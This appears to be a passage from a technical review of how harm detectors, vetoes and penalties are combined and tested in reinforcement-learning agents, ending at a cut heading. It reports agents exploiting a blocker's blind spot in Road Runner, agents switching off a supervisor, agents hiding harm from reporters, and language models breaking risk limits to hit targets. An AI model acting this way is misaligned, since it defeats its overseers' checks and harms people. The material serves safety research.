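Adding detectors also reduces the task reward's influence, even if no weights change. If a task reward and ten independent harm signals have equal spreads and equal weights, the task reward supplies only an eleventh of the total variance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) blames this kind of dilution for two of one team's four failed attempts to normalise rewards separately. The other two attempts crashed or ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence.

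Even when rewards have equal spreads, one can be easier to earn than another. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the model quickly learned to write short answers under both methods, and its accuracy fell at first. Halving the weight on length barely changed how many AIME answers were too long, and only a weight of a quarter clearly did. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO and a larger model, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A low harm score can also be easier to earn than the task reward, because refusing or doing nothing is often the easiest way to get one.

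A harm signal can also be too weak after normalisation, so the other rewards outweigh it. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a language model to care for simulated dementia patients. After training with GDPO, 7.6% of test conversations contained a serious safety violation. They then added a veto during training, which replaced all the other rewards for a violating conversation with a fixed negative advantage. Violations fell to 2.8%, and the average quality-of-care score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Their full method, which adds feedback on every turn and uses ranks instead of raw scores, reduced violations to 2.1% and raised the care score to 0.82.

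In the full method, a clean conversation's advantage is the sum of five other scores, each between −1 and 1, so it can be as low as −5. This veto therefore ranks every violation below every clean conversation only if the fixed advantage given to violations is lower than −5.

### False alarms add up

Scale does not matter to a threshold veto, which only checks whether a score is past the threshold. Vetoes have a different problem, because an action has to get past every detector. If each of n detectors blocks a fraction p of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, together they block

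1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each detector has a 2% false alarm rate, ten detectors block about 18% of harmless actions and fifty block about 64%. When a job takes twenty actions and ten detectors check each one, the chance of finishing without a false alarm is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%.

One detector with a high false alarm rate can account for most of the blocking. Suppose nine detectors each have a false alarm rate of 0.2% and a tenth has a rate of 5%. Together they block 6.7% of harmless actions, and the tenth detector is involved in about three quarters of those blocks. The kind of harm it detects then shapes the agent's behaviour more than any other kind, even if it is the least serious.

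Raising the detectors' thresholds reduces false alarms but lets more harm through. To keep the total false alarm rate at 2%, ten detectors can each have a rate of only about 0.2%, and fifty can each have about 0.04%. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for harmless and harmful actions, and it starts with 2% false alarms and 10% misses. Cutting its false alarms to 0.2% raises its misses to about 32%, and cutting them to 0.04% raises its misses to about half. Designers therefore have to divide a total allowance of false alarms among the detectors, and it makes sense to give more to those that guard against the worst harms.

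### Several detectors for the same harm

Two detectors for the same harm can catch each other's misses, unlike detectors for different harms, which add false alarms without this benefit. If the two each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. The table compares blocking rules when each detector has a 2% false alarm rate.

| Rule | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
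|---|---|---|
| One detector | 2% | 10% |
| Two detectors, block if either fires | 4.0% | 1% |
| Two detectors, block if both fire | 0.04% | 19% |
| Three detectors, block if at least two fire | 0.12% | 2.8% |

With three detectors, the two-out-of-three rule has lower error rates of both kinds than a single detector. The two-stage classifier in Claude Code works like the rule that both detectors must fire, and its second stage changed the error rates in the direction expected from the table.

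Detectors that learned from the same examples tend to miss the same cases. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both, but if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% do. If the correlation is 1, the second detector adds nothing. Similar detectors also raise fewer false alarms in total, because they tend to block the same harmless actions. A pair of near copies may therefore look good in a test that counts only false alarms. The second detector is more useful if it learned from different data or is a different kind of detector.

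Requiring agreement makes sense only among detectors for the same harm. In the original disk example, only the data-loss detector scores deleting old backups above 0.5, and only the privacy detector scores moving logs to an outside service above 0.5. If a veto required two of the three detectors to fire, the agent could take either action, and it would delete the backups.

### Multipliers that fall too far

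In constrained reinforcement learning, a detector's multiplier can fall to zero because a stricter limit already prevents the same behaviour, as in the earlier example with limits of 0.1 and 0.2 on deleting backups. If engineers then remove the stricter limit, the remaining multiplier starts at zero. With a step size of 1, each deletion raises it by 0.8, so the agent deletes backups five times in a row before it stops.

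*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) makes the detectors' multipliers and the task's weight always add up to 1. This keeps training stable, but raising one multiplier lowers all the other weights. Suppose the task and three detectors each start at 0.25, and repeated violations raise one detector's weight to 0.71. The task and the other two detectors then fall to about 0.10 each, even though the harms those two detect haven't changed.

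In a simulated driving task, a car had to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and travel in the correct direction in 99% of cases. Training first put most of the weight on the drivable area. After about 2,500 steps, the car did better on that requirement but worse on collisions, and the collision multiplier rose sharply only then.

Adding the signals before normalising them can also make a detector's multiplier less effective as violations become rarer. The detector's effective weight is then its multiplier times the standard deviation of its signal, divided by the standard deviation of the total. In a large group, a yes-or-no harm signal has a standard deviation of 0.5 if it fires on half the responses, but about 0.1 if it fires on 1% of them.

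In the driving task, the drivable-area detector had almost all the weight under this method, but the car met the requirement in only 88.7% of ordinary scenes. Normalising each signal separately raised this to 92.8%, still below the target. The same group compared its method with GDPO on school mathematics problems, treating correctness as a constraint and short answers as the goal. The largest model answered 88.7% of the problems correctly, compared with 76.8% under GDPO, which cut answers to about half the length.

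### When detectors overlap

When two penalised signals overlap, the total counts their shared part twice. Suppose a task reward and two detectors' scores each have a variance of 1 and equal weight, and the task reward varies independently of the scores. If the detectors are independent of each other, they contribute two thirds of the total's variance. If their correlation is 0.9, they contribute 79%. Adding a near copy of an existing detector therefore gives the harm it detects almost twice the influence.

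Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by whitening the scores, which makes them uncorrelated while changing them as little as possible. The weights are then applied to the whitened scores. In tool-calling experiments with three or four rewards, their method produced almost 4% more training reward than GDPO but slightly lower accuracy on new problems.

Whitening can also reverse a detector. For two signals with weights a and b, where a is larger, the lighter one gets a negative weight when the correlation is above

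2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.55. The reversal occurred in a mathematics task where the rewards for correct answers and correct format were almost identical. At a correlation of about 0.98, the weights became 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. If both signals were harm detectors, the agent would gain by triggering the one with the smaller weight whenever this didn't raise the other's score. The reversal cannot happen when the two weights are equal. Merging near-duplicate detectors before choosing weights avoids both the double counting and the reversal.

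### Drifting into a blind spot

A detector can keep its full weight and still lose its effect, because the agent learns which harmful actions it misses. An agent choosing at random would find few of these actions, but one that seeks the highest task value in effect searches for them. Suppose a detector misses 1% of harmful actions, and an agent considers 100 harmful actions that are all more rewarding than the safe options. If the misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that the detector misses at least one of the 100, in which case the agent will choose a harmful action.

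Training makes this worse because the agent repeats whatever worked. For example, an agent playing the video game Road Runner learned to get past a trained blocker. Similarly, when Li and colleagues rewarded diverse answers by counting unusual word sequences, their model earned reward in mathematics by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. It solved 22.5% of problems on average, compared with 23.4% without the diversity reward. Measuring diversity with a learned classifier that compared the meaning of answers raised the average to 26.9%. That detector was harder to fool, although an agent may still find its errors with more training.

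Testing a detector only on what the agent currently does can hide these blind spots. Balogh trained a supervising network mainly on the actions the agent was choosing at the time. The supervisor's error was about one in a million on those actions, but between 13% and 27% over all possible situations and actions. The agent could have moved into those untested situations and actions as soon as its policy changed. Training the supervisor on unchosen actions as well removed the discrepancy. Such training is easy in a small simulated world where every action can be listed, but much harder for a language model.

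### What the detector learns from

The detector can also change if it keeps learning after deployment. Balogh's source rule is that a detector should learn only from what happens to the people affected, never from the agent's own reward or other signals that do not depend on those people.

To see why, suppose a fraction f of the training weight comes from a signal that always reports that everything is fine. Balogh's detector scores acceptability, so harmless actions should get 1, and the veto blocks anything below 0.5. If the correct score for an action is ℓ, the detector settles at

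(1 − f) · ℓ + f · 1.

Missing a request for water has a correct score of 0.2, so the detector's score for it reaches 0.5 when the share f is 0.375. Poisoning has a correct score of 0, so its score reaches 0.5 when f is 0.5. The detector permits each harm once f exceeds that harm's threshold, so as f rises, it permits the less serious harm first. Trained networks matched the predicted thresholds to within 0.003.

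The misleading signal can arise without malice. A disk-cleaning agent might receive a "completed successfully" message after every deletion, including deletions of files someone needed, and counting that message as evidence of safety would have the same effect. Raising the veto threshold gives some protection. At a threshold of 0.8, the misleading share would have to reach 75% for a missed request and 80% for a poisoning. But the detector would also block more of the harmless actions that score just below the threshold.

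Balogh also tested detectors that started with mistakes. The supervisor taught three agents a rule that was too strict in one situation and failed to recognise harm in another. The agent whose detector could no longer learn kept both mistakes, while the one whose detector learned only from the effects on people corrected both. The third agent's detector learned from both those effects and the agent's own reward. It corrected the excessive strictness, but the agent exploited the missing part of the rule in four runs out of five. Learning from the agent's reward makes the detector more permissive, which corrects false alarms but preserves misses.

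Keeping task reward out of the detector's training protects the detector. Balogh calls this a gradient firewall, because updates from the agent's reward cannot change the detector's parameters. The firewall is harder to maintain when the detector and the policy share neural network layers, since learning the task then changes the detector's inputs. In that case, Balogh accepts an update to the shared layers only if a new final layer can still recover every required judgement by a set margin. The firewall does not affect which actions the agent tries, so the agent can still find harmful actions that the detector already misses.

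### Switching off the supervisor

An agent may also gain by removing whatever enforces the detectors' judgements. In another of Balogh's experiments, a supervisor ends the run whenever the agent proposes a harmful action, but the agent can use one step to switch the supervisor off. It can then pursue its own task without interruption.

Whether this pays depends on the reward for helping someone, compared with the reward for one step of the agent's own task. The threshold ratio is

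γ³p / (1 − γ + γp),

where γ is the discount factor and p is the chance that a request arrives at each step. With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, the ratio is 0.8165. If helping earns 3, the agent therefore does better by switching the supervisor off once its own task earns more than about 3.67 per step. When the task earned 6, the agents in all five runs frequently did so. If the supervisor instead corrected the agent's mistakes and let it continue, the agents almost never switched it off, but they did not learn to help either, because the supervisor did the work for them.

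The exact ratio applies only to this small world, but the incentive is more general. A detector that scores harm to people may give a low score to disabling a supervisor, because nobody is hurt at that moment. Designers have to treat interference with oversight as a harm in itself, as Nayebi does with a separate score for access to the off switch, or make sure the agent cannot interfere with it.

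## Which design does better in direct comparisons?

In most published comparisons, agents with separate or blocking detectors caused less harm than agents trained on one combined objective. However, the agents usually differed in several ways at once. An agent that learns harm separately from reward and has a veto may also have more networks, memory or tuning than its rival. Designers need to know which difference reduced the harm, because separate learning changes only the training, whereas a veto has to run for as long as the agent does.

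### A blocker trained on human interventions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an early comparison in three Atari games and defines one outcome in each as a catastrophe. In Pong, the catastrophe is moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it is shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it is losing a life on the first level, which the agent avoids mostly by staying clear of the Coyote chasing it.

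For about 4.5 hours, a person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold to avoid misses, accepting more false alarms. The blocker took over from the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. It replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones, and the agent received a penalty for each blocked action.

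The comparison agent began under the same human supervision and received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked its actions after the supervision ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never increase its net reward. The veto was therefore the only intended difference between the two agents.

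Agents with the blocker caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, they died at a rate of 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalised agents caused far fewer, but they never stopped causing them. The blocked agents also learned faster and scored higher.

The Space Invaders result is the least fair of the three because the learning algorithm clipped every reward to 1 or −1, which kept the penalty from outweighing what the agent might gain. In the other two games, the penalty was large enough in principle, so its failure needs another explanation.

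### Why the penalty wore off

Saunders and colleagues looked for the cause in Pong by counting how often the agent still proposed catastrophic actions, which the blocker then stopped. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it chose its actions partly at random.

| Catastrophic proposals per episode | Agent keeps learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent samples its actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
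| Agent always takes its top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Turning off learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent kept learning did not. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, which can also erase a penalty from a multiplier network once the agent stays away from an obstacle. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3.

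The experiment is therefore good evidence that a veto protects an agent that keeps learning. It is weaker evidence against penalties in general, because the agent with learning switched off proposed no catastrophic actions when it always took its top-rated action. A designer who relied on this would have to stop training while the agent was avoiding the danger, and the agent could then learn nothing new.

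### How the agent got past the blocker

The Road Runner figure of 0.0001 came from a second attempt. The first blocker worked well early in training, but after about 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level, where it earned more than on the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. That position looked different from the blocker's training examples, and the blocker did not intervene.

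The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. Because the deaths occurred in a game, the researchers could watch the first blocker fail and then repair it. If the deaths were real, its failure would have caused harm before the repair.

The Pong blocker, by contrast, stopped every catastrophe, even when the researchers attached it to an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Its task was much easier, since it only had to recognise a paddle near the bottom of the screen.

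Labelling is also a serious cost. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number of examples would take about 110 days. A person can therefore train a blocker fastest on an unskilled agent, although the blocker will later have to screen the actions of a skilled one.

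### Adding lookahead to the blocker

Every catastrophe in the 2017 experiment could be avoided at the last moment. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested the same type of blocker on a task in which a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The blocker worked in a version where the puck could stop within a single step, but not in one where it needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed.

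The proposed system runs the agent's policy several steps ahead in a learned model of the world. If the blocker flags any of the predicted states, a planner takes over and looks for a safe action. The system nearly eliminated catastrophes in both versions of the puck task. In three simulated robot tasks, with five training runs per task, it also prevented many catastrophes that the older blocker missed. Looking further ahead than the puck needed made little difference.

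The comparison with unblocked agents is less controlled. Xu and colleagues gave both blocked agents a memory that stored safe and unsafe experiences separately to reduce forgetting. They credit this memory for the older blocker's large advantage over the same learning algorithm without a blocker. A penalised agent with a better memory might therefore gain part of the same benefit. Penalties also helped alongside the veto. When the researchers removed them from the puck task and kept only the blocking, the agent's results varied widely and it did not settle on the best policy.

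### Separate critics without a veto

In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested separate learning by itself. In their task, a simulated pusher must slide a T-shaped block into a target position without touching a nearby round obstacle. The task reward is 5 at each step when the block is in place and −1 otherwise. The harm signal is 1 on contact with the obstacle and falls to 0 over a 10-pixel margin. The agent's penalty is 5λ times this signal, where λ is a safety weight.

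One agent had two critics, which are networks that predict long-run totals. One critic predicted task reward and the other predicted the safety penalty, and the agent maximised the weighted sum of their predictions. The other agent trained a single critic on the weighted sum of the two signals. Both agents began with the same imitation training and then practised for 800,000 steps. An attempt counted as a success only if the block reached the target without a collision.

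At safety weights of 0.1 and 1, the agent with separate critics and the agent with a summed reward reached similar success rates, though the one with separate critics trained more steadily. At weights of 5 and 10, the agent with the summed reward almost never succeeded. The agent with separate critics did only moderately worse at 5 than at the lower weights, and it still made progress at 10.

The difference cannot come from what the agents were trying to maximise. For fixed weights and exact predictions,

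Q_task + λ · Q_safety = Q_total,

where each Q is the long-run value of an action under the same policy. The two designs differ only in how well their networks learn these values. At a weight of 10, the single critic has to predict penalties of up to 50 per step alongside task rewards of 5 and −1, so a small relative error in the penalty can hide the task reward completely. Separate critics learn targets that stay on the same scale whatever the weight. Saxena and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and it fits the results.

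However, the pseudocode also caps the training target of the separate task critic at 15 and leaves the single critic uncapped. An agent that has finished the task keeps collecting 5 at every step, so without a cap the predicted total grows large. The cap makes task reward count for less against the penalty, which should hurt at high safety weights, but it also narrows the range of values the critic has to learn, which may account for some of the extra stability.

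The same researchers found a related result in long robot kitchen tasks, where each critic predicted progress towards one subgoal. Agents trained on the sum of the subgoal rewards failed on harder tasks that agents with separate critics could learn. Training on every subgoal also helped when the policy used only the prediction for the final one. Learning several signals separately can therefore improve an agent's predictions even if the rule for choosing actions stays the same.

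### When separate values meet a weighted sum

Better predictions do not remove the limits of a weighted sum. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this in Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid in which a submarine trades a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. The ten best trade-offs, one for each treasure, lie on a concave curve like the one that kept every weighted penalty from selecting option E in the disk example.

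One agent learned separate values for treasure and time and added them with fixed weights. Across 11 weight settings, it found only two of the ten trade-offs, the nearest treasure and the farthest. A Chebyshev rule found three. It picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and keeps every option that no alternative beats on all objectives, found nine.

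The order changed in a larger world with three objectives, where the agent collects objects of different shapes. The weighted sum found 12 trade-offs and the Chebyshev rule found nine, even though the Chebyshev rule can express more in theory. Pareto Q-learning could not run there because the table it uses to store values became too large.

This study gave each method ten training runs and measured how many trade-offs it could find. It did not involve harm or blocking. A designer who wants one particular balance does not need all ten, but the result matters if that balance is among the eight that the weighted sum missed.

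### Hard thresholds against soft loss aversion

A separate safety score also does not have to act as a veto. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) compared a hard threshold with several smooth rules. All of them kept separate values for performance and safety, so the experiment tested only how to combine the two.

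One of the tasks, BreakableBottles, asks an agent to deliver two bottles along a corridor. The agent can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on a tile along the way. If it does, the bottle breaks and the agent loses 50 points. In a second task, the dropped bottle stays intact and the agent can pick it up again. In a third, the agent has to move a box. It can push the box into a corner, where it stays, or take longer to push it somewhere it can be moved back. A fourth task involves doors. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated each condition 100 times.

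The thresholded agent first tries to bring its safety score up to a set level and considers performance only after that. The most successful smooth rule, called SFELLA, transforms each score x before adding them:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Each additional gain counts for less than the one before, while the penalty for losses grows exponentially. Starting from a task score of zero, an agent needs a task score of about 4.6 to make up for a safety score of −1, about 594 for −2, and about 194 million for −3. The veto weight is always finite, but it rises so steeply that large harms are almost impossible to outweigh.

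*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) reports that SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded rule on three of the four tasks and performed equally well after training. Earlier work had found that a thresholded agent sometimes stops doing anything useful during learning when the risk of crossing the threshold is too high. A smooth rule still distinguishes slightly risky actions from very risky ones, so it gives the agent some direction in such situations.

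The advantage was in learning speed, since both rules ended up equally good. The result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that a harder rule is always safer, particularly if the agent can cause damage while it learns. However, the smooth rule's veto weight depends heavily on the units of the scores. If a detector returned scores half as large, a safety score of −2 would become −1, and the task score needed to outweigh it would fall from 594 to 4.6. Smith and colleagues nevertheless found SFELLA relatively robust when they changed the scale of the objectives in their tasks.

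### A humanoid that switches on an alarm

*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an explicit alarm with single networks on a much harder physical task. A simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot performs a front flip while random disturbances push it off course. Most of the costly damage comes from its head or hands hitting the ground.

The VAPS system has three separately trained policies. One performs the flip, one abandons it and tries to land on both feet, and one falls in a way that protects the head and hands. Learned detectors estimate at every control step whether a policy can avoid a fall over roughly the next second. If the estimate for the flip drops to 0.2 or below, the robot switches to the landing policy, or to the protective fall if a landing also looks unlikely. It never switches back during the same flip. The detectors therefore veto a whole policy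 instead of a single action.

The main alternative was a single network rewarded for the flip and penalised for the same kinds of damage the protective fall was trained to avoid. The researchers tried eight penalty weights with five training runs each. Networks trained from scratch either cut the flip short or did not attempt it, so the researchers started training from the finished flip policy instead. They also trained single networks to imitate a teacher that simulated every policy after an alarm and chose one that worked.

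| Controller | Flips completed | Head contact | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip policy alone | 62.1% | 27.7% | 37.9% |
| Single network, best damage penalty | 61.9% | 24.0% | 37.9% |
| Single network, most protective imitator | 56.3% | 10.1% | 42.3% |
| Alarm with protective fall only | 59.6% | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Alarm with both backups | 59.6% | 1.6% | 26.1% |

The alarm reduced head contact from 24.0% to 1.6% but lowered the share of completed flips by 2.3 percentage points. The size of that drop depends on the threshold. At a lower threshold, the robot completed about 62% of its flips and had head contact in 4.6% of runs, so the alarm still had a large advantage when success rates were equal.

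Comparing the full system with the penalised network is somewhat unfair, because the full system has an extra backup policy. The version with only the protective fall is a closer match, since it has the same two goals as the penalised network. Its head contact was 2.0%, so the backup policy accounts for very little of the head protection, though it does account for the lower number of falls.

The detectors also had a memory of recent observations, and the penalised network did not. To check whether this mattered, Ju and colleagues gave memory to some of the imitating networks. It helped only slightly, and the best of them still had head contact in 15.4% of runs. The imitators had partly learned how to fall safely but lacked a reliable signal for when to start. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though nobody tested a penalised network with memory.

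The full system also worked on a second humanoid, a physical LimX Oli, where the policy in charge achieved its aim in 15 of 18 side flips. The researchers did not run the single networks on the physical robot, so these trials show that the alarm works on hardware but not which design works better there.

### Balogh's trials

Balogh tested a learned veto in two much smaller worlds, where every case can be checked. One is the water world from earlier sections. In the other, the agent prepares a response to a request and must avoid saying a harmful word to anyone. The agent's own task earned 60 per step, so it had a strong incentive to neglect other people. There were 162 possible starting situations with a pending request, and each run ended after at most two actions.

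| Rule for permitting actions | Runs with avoidable harm, out of 162 | Average reward from the agent's own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Exact shield that looks ahead | 0 | 22.73 |
| Learned detector with a veto | 0 | 22.73 |
| Exact shield that scores only immediate harm | 18 | 35.52 |
| No detector | 144 | 68.67 |

Balogh repeated the test with three trained networks, for a total of 486 runs without avoidable harm. The learned detector led to the same action as the lookahead shield every time. All 18 lapses without lookahead came from the poisoned-water delay described earlier. Lookahead made no difference in the speech world.

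These runs cover every starting situation in the worlds tested, so their results are conclusive for those worlds. But during training, an exact model of each world supplied the correct judgement for every type of action. The match with the shield shows that a network can store and apply those judgements, which is easier than discovering them. The table also contains no agent with a combined objective, because the agent without a detector received no penalty for harm. Since rewards were bounded, a large enough flat penalty on the actions the detector rejected would have led to the same choices.

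A separate experiment by Balogh comes closer to isolating the veto's effect. Balogh set the criteria for success in advance, then moved agents from a small training world to a larger one with new people and poisoned water. With the veto, no poisoning occurred after the move in any of five runs. Without it, three of the five agents were still poisoning people at the end of the first phase, although their detectors scored poisoning correctly. The policies had kept habits from earlier training, and correct scores without a veto did not change those habits.

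The test failed its own criteria overall. One criterion allowed at most 0.001 harmful events per step, but even a perfect agent could not have gone below 0.0118. More importantly, one of the five runs with the veto had many avoidable lapses because its detector had learned to detect only immediate harm. In a larger repeat, two of fifteen runs had the same problem.

The penalised agents in Pong failed because of forgetting, which can also damage a detector. Before the 486 runs, Balogh trained the networks on another task that deliberately blurred the difference between harmless and harmful speech. Balogh's rule for updating shared layers, described earlier, preserved every required judgement. Without that rule, one network vetoed every available action in 126 of the 162 situations, another did so in 18, and the third permitted 18 harmful utterances.

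Balogh also let agents deceive the detector with an action that hides harm from whoever reports it. When the detector learned from reports, the agent hid harm at almost every step. Real harm rose to 0.264 events per step while reported harm stayed at zero. When the detector learned from what actually happened to people, harm stayed at 0.012, close to the unavoidable level.

### What produced the advantage

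The experiments support separate learning, blocking and lookahead to different degrees. In the table, "confounds" are other differences between the two sides that could explain some of the result.

| Comparison | Most likely source of the advantage | Main confounds or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, Pong | A veto that stays on while the agent learns | Simple harm that the agent can avoid at the last moment |
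| Xu and colleagues | Lookahead | Extra exploration and graded penalties |
| Saxena and colleagues | Separate learning | A cap on one side's training targets |
| Shah and Jeewa | A rule that does not rely on weights | No harm signal, and no result in the larger world |
| Smith and colleagues | A smooth rule, which learned faster than a threshold | Equal performance after training |
| Ju and colleagues | An explicit alarm with separately trained fallbacks | More networks, and memory on one side |
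| Balogh, veto switched on or off | Blocking | Five runs in a tiny world |

Blocking has the most direct support, from Pong and from Balogh's test with and without the veto. In both, an agent kept proposing or taking harmful actions after training had given it the information to avoid them. The humanoid results also support blocking, but they depend on having good fallback policies too. Separate learning made an agent less sensitive to badly chosen weights in Saxena and colleagues' task, but had little effect on final success when the weight was suitable.

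None of these experiments compared two general-purpose agents that were identical except that one used a well-trained detector as a veto and the other used the same detector as a penalty large enough to match the veto. The dementia-care experiment by Song and colleagues came closest for language models, but it used the veto only during training.

The advantage is unlikely to be as large for general agents as it is in small worlds and robots. Pong has one forbidden region, and the humanoid has a short list of body parts to protect. An agent that works with files, software and people can cause harm in far more ways, so detecting harm would be more like the problem in Road Runner, where harm was varied and the agent earned more reward by finding what the blocker missed. A general agent may also lack a fallback action as dependable as moving the paddle up in Pong.

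Forgetting matters less for an agent whose network stays fixed after training, so the Pong result is most relevant to agents that keep learning after deployment. The need for lookahead probably applies more widely, because it appeared in both the puck task and the water world.

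## How can the balance between detectors be checked?

A team can check the balance between detectors by measuring how much each one influences the agent's behaviour. A detector's weight or threshold does not show this influence, because differences of scale, false alarms and blind spots also change it. Most of the tests deliberately give the agent opportunities to cause harm, so they need a simulator or a sandbox, which is a closed copy of the real system.

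### The payoff at which the choice flips

The flip points in the disk example were exact because every score was known. With a learned agent, testers must estimate them from its choices. They keep the situation fixed, gradually raise the reward for deleting old backups (A), and record how often the agent picks A over deleting temporary files (B). The flip point is the reward at which it picks A half the time. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) measures language models' attitude to risk in this way. A model chooses between a certain 50 tokens and an even chance of a larger reward, and the flip point is estimated by linear interpolation between the measured rewards.

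Suppose the agent picks A in 8 of 20 runs when A's reward is 8, and in 14 of 20 when it is 10. A straight line between these points reaches 50% at a reward of about 8.7. B's reward is 6, so the veto weight is about 8.7 − 6 = 2.7. With so few runs, the 95% margin of error is about 1 unit, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

Testers can also fit a curve to all the rewards at once. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) uses the standard form from the study of perception, which in different letters is

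p(t) = a + (1 − a − b) · F(t).

Here p(t) is the chance of picking A at reward t, and F rises from 0 to 1 around the flip point. The number a is how often the agent picks A when the reward gives it no reason to, and b is how often it avoids A even at very high rewards. Refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data gives a range for each number.

The upper end of the curve matters most for a veto. If a data-loss veto misses one risky deletion in twenty, the rate at which the agent chooses A rises to 5% and stays there, so it never reaches 50%. Reporting only the flip point would make the veto's weight appear infinite and leave out the 5%.

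A missing flip point may also mean the test covered too narrow a range. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) told language models to maximise points but attached a stated pain penalty to the best-scoring option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two others stopped maximising points in at least one version of the test once the stated pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, so any flip point they have lies outside the tested range.

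A second flip point can show whether the rule uses additive penalties or a multiplicative gate. If B's task value doubles from 6 to 12, A's flip point rises from 8.75 to 14.75 under penalties of weight 5, because the penalties add a fixed amount to it. Under the multiplicative gate, A's flip point doubles from 14.25 to 28.5.

Small changes in presentation can distort the result. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that reversing the order of two listed actions lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. Testers should therefore randomise the order and wording. They should also fix the payoffs in advance, as the same study shows. Twelve models received offers of 10 to 50 points and could reject any offer for a guaranteed 40. Only one switched from rejecting to accepting where the payoffs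 required, and three had no switching point. An overall rejection rate would not have distinguished these cases.

A test of the balance should increase the reward for a harmful action without asking the model to take it. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight language models economic jobs such as managing a portfolio under a limit on risky holdings. None broke that limit when a user asked them to, but when they were just given a target return to reach, two models broke it in more than 90% of the cases where they acted. In a longer test, the target rose over 30 periods, and some agents that had complied at the start began to break rules. A matched control kept its first target.

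### Freezing one detector at a time

A flip point shows how strongly the whole system resists a harm, but not which detector is responsible. Testers can find out by disabling one detector and measuring the change in every harm and in task success. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes a table of such results, with a row for each safety layer and a column for each outcome, but leaves the full experiment for later. In the disk example, with vetoes at 0.5, the results would be as follows.

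| Detector disabled | Agent's choice | Change in task value | Change in harm scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B: delete temporary files | – | – |
| Data loss | A: delete old backups | +4 | Data loss rises from 0.05 to 0.60 |
| Privacy | C: move logs to an outside service | +2 | Privacy rises from 0.05 to 0.70, data loss from 0.05 to 0.10, and disruption falls from 0.10 to 0.05 |
| Disruption | B: delete temporary files | 0 | None |

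The disruption detector makes no difference here, but it might if the most useful action caused an outage. For each harm, the test therefore needs cases in which the most useful action causes that harm.

A detector can be disabled in several ways, which can give very different measures of its influence. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) examines a gateway that screens agents' use of tools for prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack an agent. One stage is a neural classifier that judges borderline cases. Over 25,000 prompts, switching that stage off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what the system did with the cases the classifier would have judged. When the researchers instead left the system intact and set the classifier's answer themselves, they found that the classifier could change at most 152 decisions. The gateway blocked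 most borderline cases whatever the classifier's answer, and even a much stronger classifier in the same position made little difference.

It is therefore better to freeze a detector's score at 0, so that it never fires, and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Freezing the score at 1 tests the opposite extreme, but only for a detector that other stages can overrule, because a detector with a simple veto would block everything.

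If the agent keeps learning, testers need to measure the effect of the freeze both immediately and after more training. The first measurement shows the detector's current influence, and the second includes whatever the agent has learned to do without the detector.

### Detectors that cover for each other

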